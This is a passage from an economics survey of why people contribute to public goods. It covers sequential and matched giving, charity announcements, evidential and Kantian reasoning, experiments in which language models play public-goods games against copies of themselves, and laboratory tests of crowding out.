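The value of r depends on the followers' motives, and how much it matters to a leader depends on the leader's own. In the earlier examples with logarithmic utility, ten perfect altruists together cut their giving by 91 cents for each dollar that arrived from outside, and ten warm-glow altruists cut theirs by 4 cents. A leader who gives before they do has the same effect as an outside donor, so r is −0.91 when the followers are perfect altruists and −0.04 when they are warm-glow altruists. Perfect altruists respond most to influence, but when their followers are also perfect altruists, that influence discourages them from giving.

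Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, analysed what happens when a leader takes advantage of the other contributor's response. Suppose two perfect altruists have $100 each and utility ln x + ln G, where x is private consumption and G is the total fund. If they choose at the same time, each gives $33.33 and the fund holds $66.67. If one goes first, the other responds to a gift of g by giving (100 − g)/2, so each dollar from the leader reduces the follower's gift by 50 cents. The leader does best by giving nothing. The follower then gives $50, which leaves the fund a quarter smaller than when they choose at the same time.

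Warm glow limits how much total giving falls when one contributor gives first. If the leader has utility ln x + ln G + ln g and the follower is still a perfect altruist, the leader gives about $64 when both choose at the same time and $58 when the leader gives first. The total falls only from $82 to $79.

The order of giving also matters when one person wants the good more than the other. Suppose a keen household values a lighting fund of G dollars at 60 ln G dollars, a lukewarm one values it at 50 ln G, and both value each dollar they keep at one dollar. Alone, the keen household would give $60 and the lukewarm one $50. If they choose at the same time, the keen household gives $60 and the other nothing. But if the keen household can go first and refuse to pay, the lukewarm one will give $50 rather than go without lighting. The keen household, going first, would pay for everything only if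 the other would give less than about $22 alone.

A collector who wants the larger fund should therefore let the lukewarm household go first, since it will give nothing and the keen household will then give $60. An auction for the first place would produce the same order. The lukewarm household would bid up to $59 and the keen one only $49, because whoever goes first free rides on the other's gift, and the keen household gives more. Varian proved that the person who values the good least always wins such an auction.

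Uncertainty about what the follower will give discourages the leader further. Suppose the keen household thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other household will give nothing and a 10 percent chance that it will bring the fund up to $100 whatever the leader does. A dollar from the leader then increases the fund only nine times out of ten, so the leader gives $54 instead of $60.

All these results require a leader who can commit to giving only once. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, doubts that leaders can do this, since a charity would hardly turn away a second donation. In the example with two perfect altruists, a leader who had given nothing and then saw $50 in the fund would want to add $25. A follower who expects this gives less than $50. Vesterlund shows that when the leader can add to the first gift, the total is the same as if both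 had chosen at the same time.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) found that total contributions were lower when people gave in turn, though later givers sometimes punished a first giver who gave little by giving less than was in their own interest. In Nosenzo and Sefton (2012), players who could choose when to give tended to wait rather than commit early to a small gift.

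### Why charities announce gifts

Many campaigns open by announcing a large donation, even though charities should keep early gifts secret if leaders exploit their followers, and should be indifferent to announcing them if leaders can't commit. In an older telethon study that Vesterlund cites, viewers gave an average of $771 an hour when local presenters read out pledges and $412 an hour when they did not. However, the broadcasters often didn't alternate between the two as planned.

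If donors value only the total, a charity has no reason to announce gifts as they arrive. Romano and Yildirim (2001), in *Why charities announce donations*, trace the puzzle of why charities do so to that assumption. If donors also value warm glow or "snob appeal", a charity may gain from announcing gifts, provided that later donors respond to a larger first gift by giving more. Vesterlund explains that this can happen if they care enough about the private benefit of their own gifts.

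The simplest kind of warm glow cannot make the follower give more when the leader does. In the additive formula used so far, a larger gift from the leader has the same effect as any outside gift, so the follower gives less or, under pure warm glow, the same amount. For r to be positive, the leader's gift has to increase the value the follower gets from giving another dollar.

Rivalry can make a follower give more when the leader gives more. Suppose a follower with $100 feels good only about the part of their gift that exceeds half of the leader's gift, ℓ, with utility ln x + ln(g − 0.5ℓ). The follower gives 50 + 0.25ℓ, so r = 0.25. Let the leader be a perfect altruist with $100 and utility ln x + ln G. If nobody announces the leader's gift, the leader gives $22.20, the follower gives $55.60, and the fund holds about $78. If the charity announces it, the leader gives $30 to encourage a larger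 gift from the follower, who gives $57.50, and the fund reaches $87.50. Once the follower has given, the leader would prefer to have given less, so they would add nothing if the charity asked again.

In this example the follower's private motive makes the announcement worthwhile, and the leader responds to that motive without feeling any warm glow. But rivalry can also reduce giving. If the leader gives $20 less next year, the follower will give $5 less, and the fund will lose $25.

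Vesterlund also describes an explanation from Andreoni that depends on neither rivalry nor warm glow. Some projects are useless below a minimum size. If a lamp post costs $60 and no household can afford it alone, each may refuse to give because it expects the others to refuse. Once the collector can announce pledges of $40, another $20 is enough to buy the lamp post. An early pledge can therefore bring in money that people would not otherwise have given.

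### When a gift is evidence of quality

Later donors may also learn something about the charity from an announcement. In Vesterlund's model, a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless. The first of two donors can pay to find out which, and then makes a gift that the charity announces. The second donor sees the gift but does not know whether the first donor investigated. The first donor may give more afterwards.

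The second donor has reason to suspect that a large first gift is a bluff, because even a first donor who has not investigated the charity would like the second to give generously in case it is good. A first donor who knows the charity is good can rule this out by giving more than an uninformed donor would be willing to give as a bluff. The informed donor is willing to give more because a dollar to a charity known to be good is worth more than a dollar to one that may be worthless.

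Suppose each of two donors has $100 and values private spending and a good charity's fund each at its square root. If both knew that the charity was good, each would give $33 and the fund would hold $67. Now suppose that neither knows, that the first donor can investigate for $5, and that good and worthless charities alike announce gifts. A first donor who learns that the charity is good must give about $43 to convince the second, who then gives $29, for a fund of about $71. The good charity raises more than if both donors had known its quality from the start, because the first donor's need to convince the second partly offsets the temptation to free ride.

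Influence in this example depends on how much the first donor gives. If the first donor gave $42, the second would conclude that nobody had investigated and would give nothing, so the forty-third dollar brings in $29 from the second donor. After that, the second donor is already convinced, and each extra dollar from the first reduces the second's gift by 50 cents. A donor who wants to lead by example therefore needs to work out how much it takes to convince others, and has no reason to give more than that for the sake of influence.

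The result depends on the cost of investigating. If it is too high, nobody investigates and the announcement makes no difference. If it is very low, there is another equilibrium in which, without an announcement, the first donor investigates and the second free rides on what the first learned. Vesterlund considers that outcome less likely, because the equilibrium with announcements exists over a wider range of costs and raises more money for good charities.

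Prestige alone would not explain why charities announce gifts during a campaign, because they could publish the names afterwards. Fundraisers also press donors who would prefer anonymity to go public. Vesterlund quotes the chairman of the trustees of Johns Hopkins University: "If I can get somebody to be the leader, others will follow." That remark is equally consistent with signalling, rivalry and reciprocity. *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2001) reports an experiment in which followers copied an informed first donor, who correctly expected them to. This result is also consistent with all three explanations.

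If signalling is the cause, the extra money should disappear with repetition. Once everyone knows that the charity is good, the first donor no longer has to prove it, and in the example their gift falls from $43 back to $33. A charity could restore the effect by starting a new programme whose quality nobody yet knows.

### Giving first in the hope of being copied

Followers may copy a gift without drawing any conclusion from it. In *Imitation and the incentive to contribute early in a sequential public good game*, Cartwright and Patel (2010) examine when the prospect of imitation makes giving worthwhile. They find that people will want to contribute if they are early enough in the sequence and think imitation is likely enough. How early they must be depends on their preferences.

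In a simple example, four neighbours decide in turn whether to give, and each copies a gift by the person immediately before them with probability 0.7. If a gift is not copied, no further gifts follow. The first neighbour can expect a gift to bring in 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about 1.5 further gifts. The second can expect 1.2, the third 0.7, and the fourth none. At a cost of 1, the perfect altruist with a = 0.8 would give in any of the first three places. The warm-glow altruist with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 needs r to be at least 1, and so would give only in the first two. A neighbour who wants the lighting for purely selfish reasons and gets 50 cents' worth from each dollar would also give only in the first two.

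Cartwright and Patel conclude that the share of imitators seen in experiments is high enough to justify early contributions, but that larger groups weaken the incentive. In the chain, this happens if each dollar given produces a fixed total benefit that the group shares. Suppose that total is $2. With four people, each gets 50 cents, and a selfish first giver can expect to get back about $1.27 per dollar, counting the benefit from imitators' contributions. With ten people, each gets 20 cents. The first giver has nine potential followers, but the chain usually breaks long before it reaches the last of them, so the expected return falls to 65 cents.

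A larger group would not have this effect if each dollar's worth of lighting were still worth 50 cents to every neighbour. The first giver's return would instead rise slightly, because the chain could run longer. For a pure public good, any weakening of the incentive to give in a larger group must therefore have another cause, such as each person being less attentive to any one predecessor.

The last person to contribute has nobody left to influence, so the prospect of imitation gives them no reason to give. If everyone were rational, selfish and aware of this, the person before last would expect no imitation and would not give either, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier person, back to the first. Giving in order to be imitated works only because some followers copy without calculating what they will gain.

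### Not knowing one's place in line

*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) shows that selfish players can sustain full contribution without such imitators if nobody knows their place in the sequence. Each of n players gives one unit or nothing. The game multiplies the total by R, which lies between 1 and n, and divides the result equally. Before choosing, each player sees what a fixed number of immediate predecessors did, but not how many people have already played. Under the proposed rule, a player gives unless they see that someone has refused.

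Suppose there are ten players, R = 2.5, and each player sees only the previous player's choice. If everyone follows the rule, each player has a net gain of 1.5. A player who refuses keeps their unit and still receives a share of what earlier players gave, but everyone afterwards refuses too. The gain from refusing therefore depends on position, rising from 0 for the first player to 2.25 for the tenth. If players knew their positions, the tenth would refuse whatever the ninth did. The ninth, unable to influence anyone by giving, would refuse as well, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier player until nobody gave.

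A player who sees one gift and knows nothing else could be in any position from second to tenth. On average, five people have already given, so refusing has an expected payoff of 1.25, less than the 1.5 from giving. The same choice can be described in terms of influence. Each unit given returns a = 0.25 to the giver, and a gift can influence the people still to come, of whom there are four on average. The value of giving is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 4) = 1.25, against a cost of 1.

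With a view of m predecessors, full contribution is possible if

R ≥ 2[1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)]

and below this threshold nobody contributes in equilibrium. The threshold is 2 when players see one predecessor. With ten players it rises to 2.5 when they see three, because someone who sees three gifts knows that they cannot be among the first three and probably has fewer people left to influence. More information about other people's generosity can thus make generosity harder to sustain.

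Hints about position do more to discourage giving. Suppose ten players each see two predecessors and receive a signal of their position that is right half the time. The required multiplier rises from 2.2 to 3.6, because even a player whose signal indicates tenth place must be willing to give.

The result is fragile because, although no player gains by refusing, one person who fails to follow the rule can end the giving. Everybody refusing is also an equilibrium, and Gallice and Monzón's reasoning does not establish which of the two players should expect. When players see two or more predecessors, a single refusal ends all later giving, because even if the next player gives, the one after still sees the refusal. When they see only one, a player can restart the giving, and for high values of R the equilibrium requires players to give after some refusals. Real donors include people who will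 never give, so giving under a rule that stops at the first of them would not last long.

### Matching offers

In a matching offer, a sponsor promises to add a fixed amount for every dollar that others give. This sets r by contract, so the donor need not guess how followers will behave. With the numbers from the start of this section and a cost of 1, a match of 25 cents per dollar is enough to persuade the perfect altruist to give, while the warm-glow altruist needs a match of a full dollar. Gallice and Monzón suggest also using matching to raise a project's return above the threshold for full contribution. If R is 1.8, a match of 25 cents per dollar raises it to 2.25.

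A perfect altruist should ask what the sponsor would otherwise have done with the money. If the sponsor would have given it to the same charity anyway, the offer does not change the total and the true r is zero. A donor who values the total will not respond to such an offer, just as perfect altruists do not respond to a subsidy that comes out of the public good's own budget. A donor who takes pride in unlocking the sponsor's money may still respond.

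Holding a and b constant also exaggerates the response to a large match, because an extra dollar becomes less valuable as the fund grows. For example, a household with $100 and utility ln x + ln G, whose neighbours have given $20, gives $40 without a match and $45 with a one-for-one match. A pure warm-glow giver with utility ln x + ln g gives $50 either way, even if matched dollars count towards the glow. The response measured in field experiments on matching therefore depends on both donors' motives and how much the cause still needs.

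The sponsor has a clearer reason to favor the match. In that example, the sponsor pays $45 and the household gives $5 more than it would have without the offer, an influence of about 0.11. If the sponsor had instead put $45 into the fund first, the household would have cut its gift from $40 to $17.50, an influence of −0.5. The fund holds $110 after the match and $82.50 after the outright gift, at the same cost to the sponsor. A perfect altruist who can make a credible conditional offer should often prefer it to an unconditional gift.

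Varian extends this by letting two households each choose a rate at which to subsidise the other's gifts. Giving a dollar to the fund costs a dollar, but getting the other household to give a dollar through a 10 percent subsidy costs only 10 cents, so each wants to subsidise the other. If both value a fund of G dollars at 50 ln G dollars, they provide $50 between them without subsidies. In the equilibrium with subsidies, each covers half the cost of the other's gifts, so giving a dollar costs either household only 50 cents, and the fund grows to the efficient $100. The scheme requires the households to keep their promises and to know each other's preferences well enough to choose the rates.

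### Altruists who do better by acting selfishly

When r is negative and nobody can make conditional offers, a perfect altruist may have a reason to appear less generous than they are. Hahn and Ritz (2014), in *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision*, develop this argument mainly for countries that cut carbon emissions. Each country benefits from total cuts and pays for its own. A country's altruism, θ, is the weight it places on the other's net benefit, from 0 for a selfish country to 1 for one that values both equally. When one country cuts more, the other cuts less. The fraction of the extra cuts lost in this way is called "leakage", which is −r in the notation used here.

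A country with θ = 1 is a perfect altruist in the sense that it values the total gain after everyone's costs. This differs slightly from the condition a(1 + r) + b ≥ c, which leaves out the cost of what others give. If a gift causes someone else to spend less, an altruist who cares about that person should count the saving.

Before choosing its cuts, each country can commit to a policy that gives the other's interests less weight than it really gives them. Hahn and Ritz prove that both countries should hold back in this way, at least a little, unless both are fully altruistic. At the point where a perfect altruist would stop, the benefits of the last small piece of effort barely exceed its costs, so omitting it loses almost nothing. The other country then does more, which is a clear gain because it was doing less than would be best for the two countries together.

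In a numerical example, the marginal benefit to each country is 12 minus total cuts, and each country's marginal cost equals its own cuts. Country A is fully altruistic and country B is selfish, so B cuts half a unit less for each extra unit that A cuts.

| Weight A's policy gives to B | A's cuts | B's cuts | Total cuts | Combined net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 112.0 |
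| 0.5 | 5.14 | 3.43 | 8.57 | 113.1 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 112.5 |

In this example, A does best by acting on half of its altruism, because its last units of cuts are expensive and B can cut more cheaply. But total cuts are lower than under full altruism, so the policy would not appeal to someone who judged it only by the state of the atmosphere. The gain is also modest. If B shared A's altruism and both acted on it, the combined net benefit would be 115.2.

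In other cases the best policy is to show no altruism at all. With leakage of one half, A should act entirely selfishly if an extra unit of cuts is worth at least twice as much to A as to B, because A then loses too much when B reduces its own cuts. A mildly altruistic country should do the same even when the benefits are equal. Hahn and Ritz give an example with θ = 1 for one country and θ = 6/13, or about 0.46, for the other. The first should act on half of its altruism and the second on almost none, so an observer would think the second was selfish. Hahn and Ritz apply the same logic to a parent who would like to help with homework four days a week but helps on only two, because the child does less when help is available.

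Altruism in the follower increases leakage. If B also cares about A, it has a further reason to do less when A does more, because A's own effort has already met part of A's need. In the numerical example, leakage rises from 50 percent when B acts selfishly to 67 percent when it acts on full altruism. Two fully altruistic countries still have no reason to hold back effort, because each takes the other's costs and benefits into account.

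How much this advice matters depends first on the size of the leakage. Hahn and Ritz report that most estimates for climate policy lie between 5 and 40 percent, with many below 20. At 20 percent, a fully altruistic country whose partner is selfish and benefits equally should still act on 80 percent of its altruism. A donor to a large charity whose other supporters barely respond has even less reason to hold back.

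A more serious difficulty is that A must commit to its smaller cuts. Once B has settled on cuts of 3.43, A would like to raise its own from 5.14 to 5.71. If B foresees this, it will cut less, and the two end up at 6 and 3, as if A had never tried to hold back. Hahn and Ritz propose that citizens delegate the decision to a politician less altruistic than themselves, or to an agency with fixed rules. Private donors rarely have such a way to commit, which is the same weakness that Vesterlund found in Varian's model. Holding back also achieves nothing if other contributors can't see what the donor gives.

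The argument also assumes that followers respond to a donor's restraint by giving more. If they instead copy the donor, compete with it or treat its gift as a sign of quality, r is positive, and the cause loses more than a dollar for each dollar the donor strategically withholds. A large foundation that holds back to make room for others may persuade them that the project isn't worth funding. Before holding back, an altruist needs to know whether r is positive or negative in their case.

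Hahn and Ritz find that warm glow does not remove the incentive to hold back, as long as the giver also benefits when others do more. At the giver's preferred amount, giving slightly less sacrifices almost no warm glow but still leads others to do more. The incentive disappears under pure warm glow, because a giver who is indifferent to the total gains nothing from others' contributions.

A contributor can use a conditional promise to encourage others to give without concealing its own altruism. The European Union once offered to raise its planned emissions cut for 2020 from 20 to 30 percent if less-developed countries accepted certain targets, but it never activated the offer. Such a promise can make r positive over some range, because the other side gains by doing more. According to Hahn and Ritz, earlier theoretical work on these promises reached mixed conclusions, and in some models matching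 by only some of the contributors reduces the supply of the public good.

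## Theory: when a choice is evidence of how similar agents choose

So far, one person's gift has changed another's only if the other person learned of it. But suppose two neighbours who tend to think alike receive the same letter from the lighting fund on the same evening, and neither can see what the other does. If one decides to give, that is some reason to expect that the other will too. Their gifts match because the same way of thinking produces both, not because one causes the other.

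Philosophers disagree about whether this evidence should affect the decision. Under causal decision theory, people should count only what their act brings about, so the other neighbour's gift is irrelevant. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, so the other gift counts too.

Let N be the number of other people, and let ρ be how much likelier each of them is to give a unit if this person gives one than if this person doesn't. An evidential reasoner gives when

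a(1 + ρN) + b ≥ c

This is the earlier condition for influence, with ρN replacing r. A donor influences others by being seen to give, but ρ can be high even between people who will never meet.

### Many people who each care a little

The argument matters most for moral public goods that many people value slightly. In an example from *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), a kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. If welfare is the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving away a dollar at one cent. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble gives the peasants $1,000, which each noble values at $10. So all the nobles would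 vote for the tax, even though none of them will donate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) credits Milton Friedman with first identifying this problem.

Forethought, a research organisation, sets the problem in a future where a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can spend their galaxy's resources on a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or on a good everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values their private good a thousand times as much as the shared one and does not value other people's private goods.

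Suppose spending a galaxy on the private good is worth 1 to its owner, and spending it on the shared good is worth 0.001 to everybody. Someone who switches to the shared good alone loses 1 and gains 0.001. If all million owners switch, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 instead of 1. But a person who held back while the rest switched would get almost 1,001, so everyone has an incentive to free ride. Joint funding becomes worthwhile once the group exceeds a thousand people, because more than 1,000 contributions worth 0.001 each to every member add up to more than the 1 each member gives up.

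### Why a contract may not be enough

Forethought was at first optimistic that people could solve this problem with voluntary contracts. An assurance contract, for example, commits its signatories to pay only if enough people sign. If it requires everyone to sign, a single refusal voids it, even a mistaken one. If it requires 90 percent, a signature makes a difference only when it brings the total to the threshold. Otherwise the signatory either pays nothing because the contract failed or pays for something they could have had free.

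Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If 900 of them sign and pay a dollar each, everybody gets a benefit worth $9. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same positive probability, that probability is 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value each dollar at a thousandth of a cent, success would bring each of them $900 worth of benefit for $1, but solving Forethought's equation gives a chance of success of about one in a thousand. (Forethought prints 0.001 percent, apparently the probability 0.001 with a percent sign added.)

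Some contracts also promise signatories a small payment if too few people sign. This does little to stop free riding, because a free rider hopes that the contract will succeed without them. Forethought argues that if people could alter their own values, someone might even stop caring about the shared good before the organiser called, leaving the organiser no reason to include them. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds and doesn't rule out that one might work, but for now it favours taxation.

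### Why evidential reasoning removes the temptation

Even without a contract or enforcement, an evidential reasoner who expects others to choose the same way cannot expect to free ride, because keeping the money would be evidence that the others are keeping theirs. In the million-person example, switching is worthwhile if ρ is at least 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, switching is worth about 10 to each person, against a cost of 1.

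Forethought extends this reasoning to agents too far away for any signal to reach, an idea that proponents call evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain huge numbers of such agents, including some who make decisions in much the same way as people here. Even a dictator who owned everything on Earth, and so had nobody to make a contract with, might have reason to fund what those agents also value.

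The size of the incentive depends on the number of correlated agents who share one's concern for the common good, divided by the number who share one's private aims. Suppose a million agents share the concern for the common good, and 500 of them are exact copies who also share the private aims. If one moves a dollar from private to shared spending, the shared good then gains 2,000 times as many dollars as the private good loses. That justifies the switch for someone who values a dollar of the private good a thousand times as much as a dollar of the shared good. With 5,000 copies, the ratio falls to 200 and the switch isn't worthwhile. A more exact version would weight each agent by the strength of the correlation.

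The argument applies only if agents make similar decisions even though their private aims differ, and Forethought's own writers disagree about how often that happens. The agents must also accept evidential reasoning. People who reason causally can still free ride on those who don't.

Publicising gifts may influence neighbours who have yet to decide, but once a neighbour has read the list of last night's gifts, their own choice gives them no further evidence about those gifts. Repetition may also weaken the argument. If a neighbour skips a few months and finds that the others gave as usual, they should lower their estimate of ρ, and a contribution that depended on a high estimate won't last.

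### Which motive responds

The table shows what three agents each think giving a unit is worth when ρ is 1 percent. They are the earlier perfect altruist with a = 0.8, the earlier warm-glow altruist with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and a pure warm-glow giver with b = 0.8.

| Other people, N | Perfect altruist | Warm-glow altruist | Pure warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
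| 100 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 8.80 | 2.80 | 0.80 |

At a cost of 1, the perfect altruist gives once there are 25 correlated people and the warm-glow altruist once there are 100. The pure warm-glow giver never gives, because other people's matching gifts produce a glow only for those people. This comparison is an inference from the formula. Forethought contrasts shared goods with private ones and does not discuss warm glow. The comparison also suggests that the difference between the perfect altruist and the warm-glow altruist matters less in a very large group, where even a slight concern for the total can outweigh everything else.

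Evidential reasoning can therefore reverse the finding that perfect altruists stop giving as the group grows. In the earlier example, a hundred altruists with $100 each gave only 99 cents apiece. If each is certain that the rest will match any change, they each give $50, whatever the size of the group. If an extra dollar from one is evidence of only 10 cents more from each of the others, each of the hundred gives about $9.80. Even in a group of millions, each would still give more than $9.

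### People who spend a fixed share

Forethought points out that real people may not respond to such discounts at all. People who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely cut their private spending to give more. They seem to set aside a fixed share of their resources for shared causes, whatever that share can buy. If so, they would give the same amount even if the shared good became a thousand times cheaper, though their giving would achieve more.

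A pure warm-glow giver with logarithmic utility behaves this way, giving a fixed share of the budget. The link to warm glow is again an inference. Forethought instead explains the fixed share as the result of bargaining between a person's selfish and public-spirited sides. The public-spirited side cares only about shared goods, yet the person still gives a fixed share, so a fixed share is weak evidence of warm glow.

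One objection to Christiano's account is that donations to the distant poor are not attempts to end poverty. People who wanted to end it would press for binding international agreements on aid, as they do on pollution and arms control. Small individual gifts look more like a wish to be seen as a good person, even if only by oneself. That would be warm glow in the broad sense that includes prestige.

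This seems plausible for many donors, but the lack of agreements is weak evidence for it. Many rich countries accepted a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but most have missed it. Governments also struggle to make binding agreements about goods their citizens clearly want for themselves.

### Acting as if others would do the same

A person can give weight to what would happen if others acted as they do, without believing that others will. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, use a model that Weibull developed with Ingela Alger. In this model, a person called *homo moralis* judges a rule of conduct by how they would fare if each of the others adopted it with probability κ. A person with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 follows Kant's instruction to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. Fosgerau and Weibull stress that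 κ is "a preference parameter, not a belief".

For two people, Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, writes the utility as

U = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π is the person's material payoff, x their own strategy and y the other person's. Suppose each dollar in a fund is worth 80 cents to each of two neighbours. Giving a dollar alone costs a neighbour 20 cents on balance, but if both give a dollar, each gains 60 cents. *Homo moralis* gives if 0.6κ ≥ 0.2(1 − κ), which means κ must be at least 0.25. An evidential reasoner with the same payoffs would need ρ to be at least 0.25.

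The evidential reasoner and *Homo moralis* act differently if the first neighbour learns that the second has refused to give. The evidential reasoner keeps the money, because giving can no longer be evidence that the second neighbour will give too. *Homo moralis* still gives, because the choice rests on what would happen if both neighbours acted the same way, whatever the second actually does. Contributions made for this reason are therefore more likely to continue after disappointing news about others.

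Fosgerau and Weibull cite laboratory estimates that put the average κ at 0.13, which is too low to produce a gift in the two-neighbour example. But if everyone in a very large group had this κ and a material payoff of ln x + ln G, each would give about $11.50 out of $100. A selfish person with the same payoff would give almost nothing in such a group. Rivero-Wildemauwe finds that when a buyer or seller has private information and every trade is worthwhile, any κ between 0 and 1, however small, is enough for all the trades to happen, whereas altruism has to be fairly strong.

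*Homo moralis* also differs from a warm-glow giver when the state intervenes. Suppose a product does $10 of environmental damage, spread over a large population, and κ is 0.13. Without a tax, *homo moralis* buys the product only if it is worth at least $1.30 more to them than its price. Suppose the state then adds a $10 tax and shares out the revenue equally. If everyone followed the same rule, each extra purchase would bring the population $10 of damage and $10 of revenue. A consumer who knows about the refund therefore drops the $1.30 margin and buys as a selfish person would. One who doesn't know about it keeps the margin, and if all consumers are like this, the best tax is $8.70.

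Warm glow comes from the act of holding back, so a refund gives no reason to stop. *Homo moralis* holds back voluntarily only while doing so would still do some good if others joined in. A strict cap on emissions can also remove that reason for restraint, because extra purchases would then raise the price of permits rather than the amount of pollution.

### Kantians among selfish and unequal people

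In John Roemer's version of Kantian reasoning, a person considers whether they would gain if everyone multiplied their contribution by the same factor. Contributions are in equilibrium when nobody wants such a change. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) examines what happens when a person who reasons this way interacts with a selfish player.

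Suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to both players, and contributing x units costs the giver x²/2. Two selfish players contribute 1 each and end up with 1.5 each. Two Kantians contribute 2 each and end up with 2 each. When a selfish player is paired with a Kantian, the selfish player contributes 1 and ends up with 2.12, while the Kantian contributes 1.62 and ends up with 1.31. The selfish player does better than a Kantian paired with another Kantian, and the Kantian would have ended up with 1.5 by acting selfishly.

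Sloev and Lianos show that a small change to the test prevents this. In their version, the Kantian scales only the part of each contribution above the selfish level of 1. The selfish player's excess is zero and stays zero when scaled, so the Kantian can't imagine the other player giving more, and contributes 1 as well. Two Kantians can still contribute 2 each, so being a Kantian never gives a lower payoff than being selfish and sometimes gives a higher one. The solution assumes that players can recognise each other's type and that two Kantians settle on the better of two possible equilibria. The second assumption is needed because contributing 1 each also passes the revised test.

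Inequality can keep a Kantian rule from benefiting everyone, even when everyone is willing to follow it. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies two people with utility ln x + ln G who could bind themselves to such a rule. If they scale their contributions in proportion, each gives half of what they have. The poorer person is then better off than under ordinary voluntary giving only if the richer one has less than 5/4 times as much.

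Suppose they have $100 and $130. Under ordinary giving, the poorer person gives $23.33, the richer gives $53.33, and both keep $76.67. Under the Kantian rule, they give $50 and $65. The fund grows from $76.67 to $115, but the poorer person gives more than twice as much and ends up slightly worse off. If the richer person first transferred $5 to the poorer, both would be better off under the rule than under ordinary giving.

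They could instead scale what they keep, which allows many divisions. In one, each keeps $57.50, so the fund is again $115, but the poorer person gives $42.50 and the richer gives $72.50. The poorer person prefers this division, while the richer prefers each giving the same share of income. People therefore have to agree on what counts as the same before "What if everyone did the same?" has a single answer.

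### Language models that play themselves

AI language models allow a direct test, because a model can play against copies of itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play 20-round public-goods games. In the two-player version, each point put into the pot returned 0.8 points to each player. Even a selfish model should therefore have given everything if it expected its copy to match it, because when each player put in a point, each got 1.6 points back.

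The models behaved less consistently. In the first study, Long and Teplica told some models, falsely, that their opponent was the same model. When told this, three of the four tended to give more if instructed to maximise their own payoff, but less if instructed to put collective welfare first. The differences reached about 4 points out of 10. They were mostly smaller, and sometimes reversed, when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who they were playing.

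In a third study, four copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions and Qwen3 with selfish instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies of themselves. Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Long and Teplica had asked the models for their reasons in the first study, and the models seldom mentioned playing themselves, so even the increases are poor evidence of evidential reasoning.

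Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested whether similar models cooperate better. They measured how similarly 23 models internally processed the same texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had all 276 possible pairs play a five-round public-goods game. A similarity of 1 rather than 0 predicted final holdings about 30 to 35 percent higher. Similarity still predicted higher holdings after they controlled for the difference between the two models' contributions.

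But each model saw its partner's choice and reasoning after every round, so similar models may simply have understood and responded to each other better, which would be influence. To isolate the evidential effect, the models would have to choose once, without seeing anything their partner had done.

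## Experiments and surveys on why individual donors give

The neutrality result implies that a tax spent on a cause reduces the taxpayer's own gift dollar for dollar. Experimenters have run many versions of a test of this prediction since the early 1990s, and their estimates range from no crowding out to complete crowding out.

### Taxing people in the laboratory

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 students into groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and a table showing their earnings for every combination of their own and their partners' contributions to a common pot. He designed the table so that players who cared only about their own earnings would contribute three tokens each and earn 61 cents apiece, although contributing six each would have earned them $1.09. In some groups, each player's first two tokens went into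 the pot automatically, which amounted to a tax. Selfish players should then have added one token each, leaving the total unchanged.

Over 20 rounds, untaxed players contributed 2.78 tokens on average and taxed players 3.35, counting the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised total contributions by 0.57 tokens, so crowding out was 71.5 percent. Andreoni reshuffled the groups every four rounds. In the last round before each reshuffle, when players had no more rounds with their current partners, crowding out rose to 84 percent.

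Part of the effect is mechanical, because a taxed player cannot put in less than two tokens, whereas untaxed players put in none or one about 16 percent of the time. If all those low choices had been two tokens, the untaxed average would have been about 3.03, and crowding out over the 20 rounds would have been 84 percent instead of 71.5. But the two-token minimum cannot explain why taxed players also chose four or more tokens more often, 39 percent of the time against 26 percent for untaxed players.

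Andreoni suggested that people enjoy giving but dislike being taken advantage of, and that the tax reassured them their partners would contribute at least something. He also credited Vernon Smith with an explanation that needs no warm glow, in which players want the higher joint earnings but protect themselves against partners who won't cooperate.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, raised the more basic objection that Andreoni's prediction assumes players care only about their own earnings. If players also care about their partners' earnings, three, four or five tokens each can all be equilibria, with or without the tax. A group of perfect altruists might therefore show almost any amount of crowding out, depending on which equilibrium it reached.

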